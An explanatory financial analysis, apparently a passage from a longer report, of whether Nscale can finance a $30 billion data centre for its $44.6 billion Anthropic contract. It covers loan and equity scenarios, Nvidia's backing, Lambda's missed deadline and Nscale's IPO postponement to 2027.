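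### Whether the contract would repay the money

Suppose Anthropic's building costs $30 billion, opens all at once and brings in the full $44.6 billion in equal payments over six years. Suppose also that shareholders provide $6 billion and lenders provide the other $24 billion at 8% interest, and that Nscale repays the lenders in equal yearly amounts by the end of the contract.

In this example, running the building costs 25% of revenue, the proportion implied by the "illustrative" revenue and profit figures Nscale gave investors.

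| | Per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's payments | $7.43 billion | $44.6 billion |
| Operating costs | $1.86 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Loan repayments and interest | $5.19 billion | $31.1 billion |
| Left for shareholders | $0.38 billion | $2.3 billion |

The lenders get all their money back with interest, but the shareholders recover only $2.3 billion of their $6 billion by the end of the contract. Operating costs and interest must come out of the $14.6 billion difference between Anthropic's payments and the cost of the project, which leaves no comfortable profit.

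Shareholders would still own a building, a power plant and a lot of old chips, with no debt against them. By simple proportion, the building and its share of the power plant would cost about $8 billion under the original plan. If they were still worth that much at the end, shareholders would have made 10% to 11% a year, a modest return for such a risky project. If Nscale found no new tenant and the site was worth little, shareholders would lose more than half their investment.

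The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Shareholders put in | Left for them over six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Interest at 10% | $6.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Operating costs at 15% of revenue | $6.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Project costs $24 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Project costs $35 billion | $7.0 billion | A shortfall of $2.9 billion |

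Operating costs could well be below 25%, because Nscale's company-wide figures include sites where it rents space, while at Monarch it will own the building. But it will also have to run its own power plant there, which it doesn't do at most sites.

The last row matters because $30 billion is Nscale's lowest figure. At $35 billion, Anthropic's payments wouldn't cover the loan, and no careful lender would provide $28 billion on those terms. Nscale would have to borrow less or find lenders willing to be repaid partly after Anthropic's contract ends. A longer loan for the building and power plant would be reasonable, since they will outlast the contract, but those lenders would depend on a tenant who hasn't yet signed.

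The example also leaves out interest during construction. If Nscale drew the $24 billion evenly over the year before opening, it would owe nearly $1 billion in interest before Anthropic paid anything. Once it had drawn the full loan, each month of delay would add $160 million.

### Why the cost is higher than the campus plan suggests

Anthropic's building has a proportional share of about $24 billion in the $71 billion campus estimate, so Nscale's new figure is at least $6 billion higher.

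Server prices alone could explain the difference. This building's share of the chip budget in the planning documents is $16 billion, compared with about $23 billion at Measured AI's server prices. Adding $8 billion for the building and its part of the power plant brings the higher figure to $31 billion, very close to Nscale's.

Other costs could explain part of the gap, in which case servers would explain less of it. The budget for the first building on a campus often includes roads, gas connections and other works that later buildings will share. Nscale may also have counted interest during construction and a reserve for overruns, which a planning estimate could leave out.

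Accounts also differ on what the $30 billion is for. Dina says it is for Nscale's "Anthropic campus", while 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese account of the December reports, says it is for a single data centre. The second reading makes more sense because the money would pay for less than half of the three-building plan, and Nscale had no signed tenant for the other two buildings.

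### What Nvidia does for Nscale

Nvidia is the company most able to help with the missing money, and it already supports Nscale in several ways. It committed $2 billion, most of the September convertible financing. Dina notes that Nscale's first prospectus had disclosed only $1 billion. TechFeed reports that Nscale also approached Third Point, an American investment firm, for the round.

Nvidia is also a customer of Nscale and guarantees $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations in Texas. If Nscale stops paying the rent, Nvidia has to pay it, so the landlord can rely on Nvidia's credit.

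Nvidia has a good commercial reason to do all this. More than half of the $30 billion will probably go on servers built around its chips, so a $2 billion investment could help generate sales several times as large. But Nvidia's support is weak evidence that the project is sound, because Nvidia could profit from the chips even if Nscale's shareholders lost money.

The amended prospectus warns that, despite the investment, Nvidia doesn't have to give Nscale "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products".

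On the day Nscale filed that warning, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Information, cited by Dina, reported that venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals afterwards. It also reported that deals at Nscale and at Firmus, another builder of AI data centres, depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace.

These are outsiders' expectations, and the $2 billion was already committed when Huang left. His departure matters more for what Nscale might ask for next. If lenders wanted Nvidia to guarantee the $24 billion loan in the example, that guarantee would be about 28 times as large as the Texas one. Any new management would probably examine such a request closely, because Nvidia would bear most of the risk of a building that Anthropic can refuse to pay for if it is late.

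### Lambda's missed deadline

Anthropic can already cancel its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because of a missed deadline, as it disclosed in the 10 November amendment to its prospectus.

Patience says Lambda had to secure a lease on the data centre by the deadline, while 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) says it had to finish building the data centre. The lease is much more likely, because the contract would hardly have required Lambda to build a 350-megawatt data centre in the about ten weeks between the news of the agreement and Anthropic's filing.

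Anthropic said it did not currently intend to cancel. It still needed the computers, and the right to cancel strengthens its position if Lambda asks for more time.

A customer's right to cancel can make it harder for the supplier to borrow, even if the customer hasn't used it. A bank won't want to lend billions of dollars against a contract that the customer could end the next day, so Lambda may need Anthropic to formally waive the right before it can raise all the money. Nscale could be in the same position if its contracts set a deadline for securing finance and it misses that deadline. Even if Anthropic were willing to wait, Nscale's lenders would want it to commit to that in writing.

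In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed about $10 billion of additional purchases from Microsoft and Google, running to 2033. 金融界 takes the filing as a sign that Anthropic is watching smaller suppliers' progress carefully. The new purchases are too small to replace Lambda's contract, and Anthropic may have wanted them anyway. But they show that Anthropic could buy computing elsewhere while Lambda and Nscale were looking for buildings and money.

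Lambda's trouble also began before Huang resigned, so the change at Nvidia can't have caused it. Having Nvidia as a shareholder, chip supplier and intended tenant of the building evidently wasn't enough to keep the project on schedule.

### The listing moves to 2027

*The Telegraph* reported on 10 November that Nscale's executives were considering delaying the listing until 2027. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (Coglianese, 2026, *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*). Nscale filed its amended prospectus two days later, so it hadn't abandoned the plan to list.

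On 3 December, news reports citing people familiar with the matter said the listing had moved to 2027. Nscale was considering the first quarter, most likely March, although the date could still change, possibly to an earlier one. According to 东方财富网, Nscale had hoped to list in New York before the end of 2026.

The clearest obstacle was the price. Nscale's managers wanted a valuation above $30 billion, while investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. Their range was 10% to 30% above the March valuation, although Nscale's signed and active contracts had nearly tripled since the end of 2025. Investors evidently placed little value on the new contracts, perhaps because the largest one depended on money Nscale didn't have.

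A lower valuation makes raising equity for Monarch more expensive. If Nscale sold $6 billion of new shares at a valuation of $17.5 billion before the sale, the buyers would own about 26% of the company. At $30 billion, they would own about 17%. Existing shareholders such as Aker therefore have a reason to wait for a better price, provided Nscale doesn't lose the contract by waiting.

Investors had also become more cautious about AI cloud companies in general. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in November and were still far below their earlier highs. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) adds that Nscale had run into problems building data centres in Britain and Norway. Those problems were specific to Nscale and would have been hard to explain to prospective shareholders, who were being asked to trust it with a much bigger project.

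Weak share prices don't fully explain Nscale's postponement, because Anthropic completed a record listing in the same month at a price above its expected range. Investors were willing to pay a great deal for Anthropic, which rents computers, but were much less eager to own a company that borrows to build them. This may be partly because Anthropic already had large sales, while most of Nscale's were years away.

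People familiar with the plan said that going public would let Nscale sell shares and reach a wider range of lenders, so the delay matters for both the equity and the debt. Nscale could raise some of the money privately in the meantime, as it did in September, but the equity alone in the example is nearly twice the size of that round.

Nscale also needs cash for its ordinary business. It had previously said its existing resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need additional funding during 2027. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete. The savings on salaries will help Nscale last until March, but they are too small to make a noticeable difference to a $30 billion project.

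### The site and the time left

Nscale doesn't appear to have announced any construction milestone for Anthropic's building by early December. The December reports repeated Nscale's earlier statement that it could deliver up to 2 gigawatts at Monarch by the first half of 2028. 东方财富网 describes the 2 gigawatts as computing capacity, but the figure matches the planned output of the power plant.

A listing in March would not by itself make the first chips late. Nscale doesn't need all $30 billion at once, and it doesn't need most of the money for servers until the racks are ready to ship. If it installed the servers in ten equal stages, those for the first stage would cost perhaps $2 billion.

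Nscale needs money for the building and power plant sooner. Crews have to build the halls, connect the gas and test the engines and cooling before any racks can run, so Nscale needs several billion dollars well before late 2027. If it raised that money only after a March listing, it would have about eight months to finish the first part of the building. It could give itself more time by borrowing for construction before the listing, but lenders would then have to accept a project that had no air permit and still lacked most of its finance.
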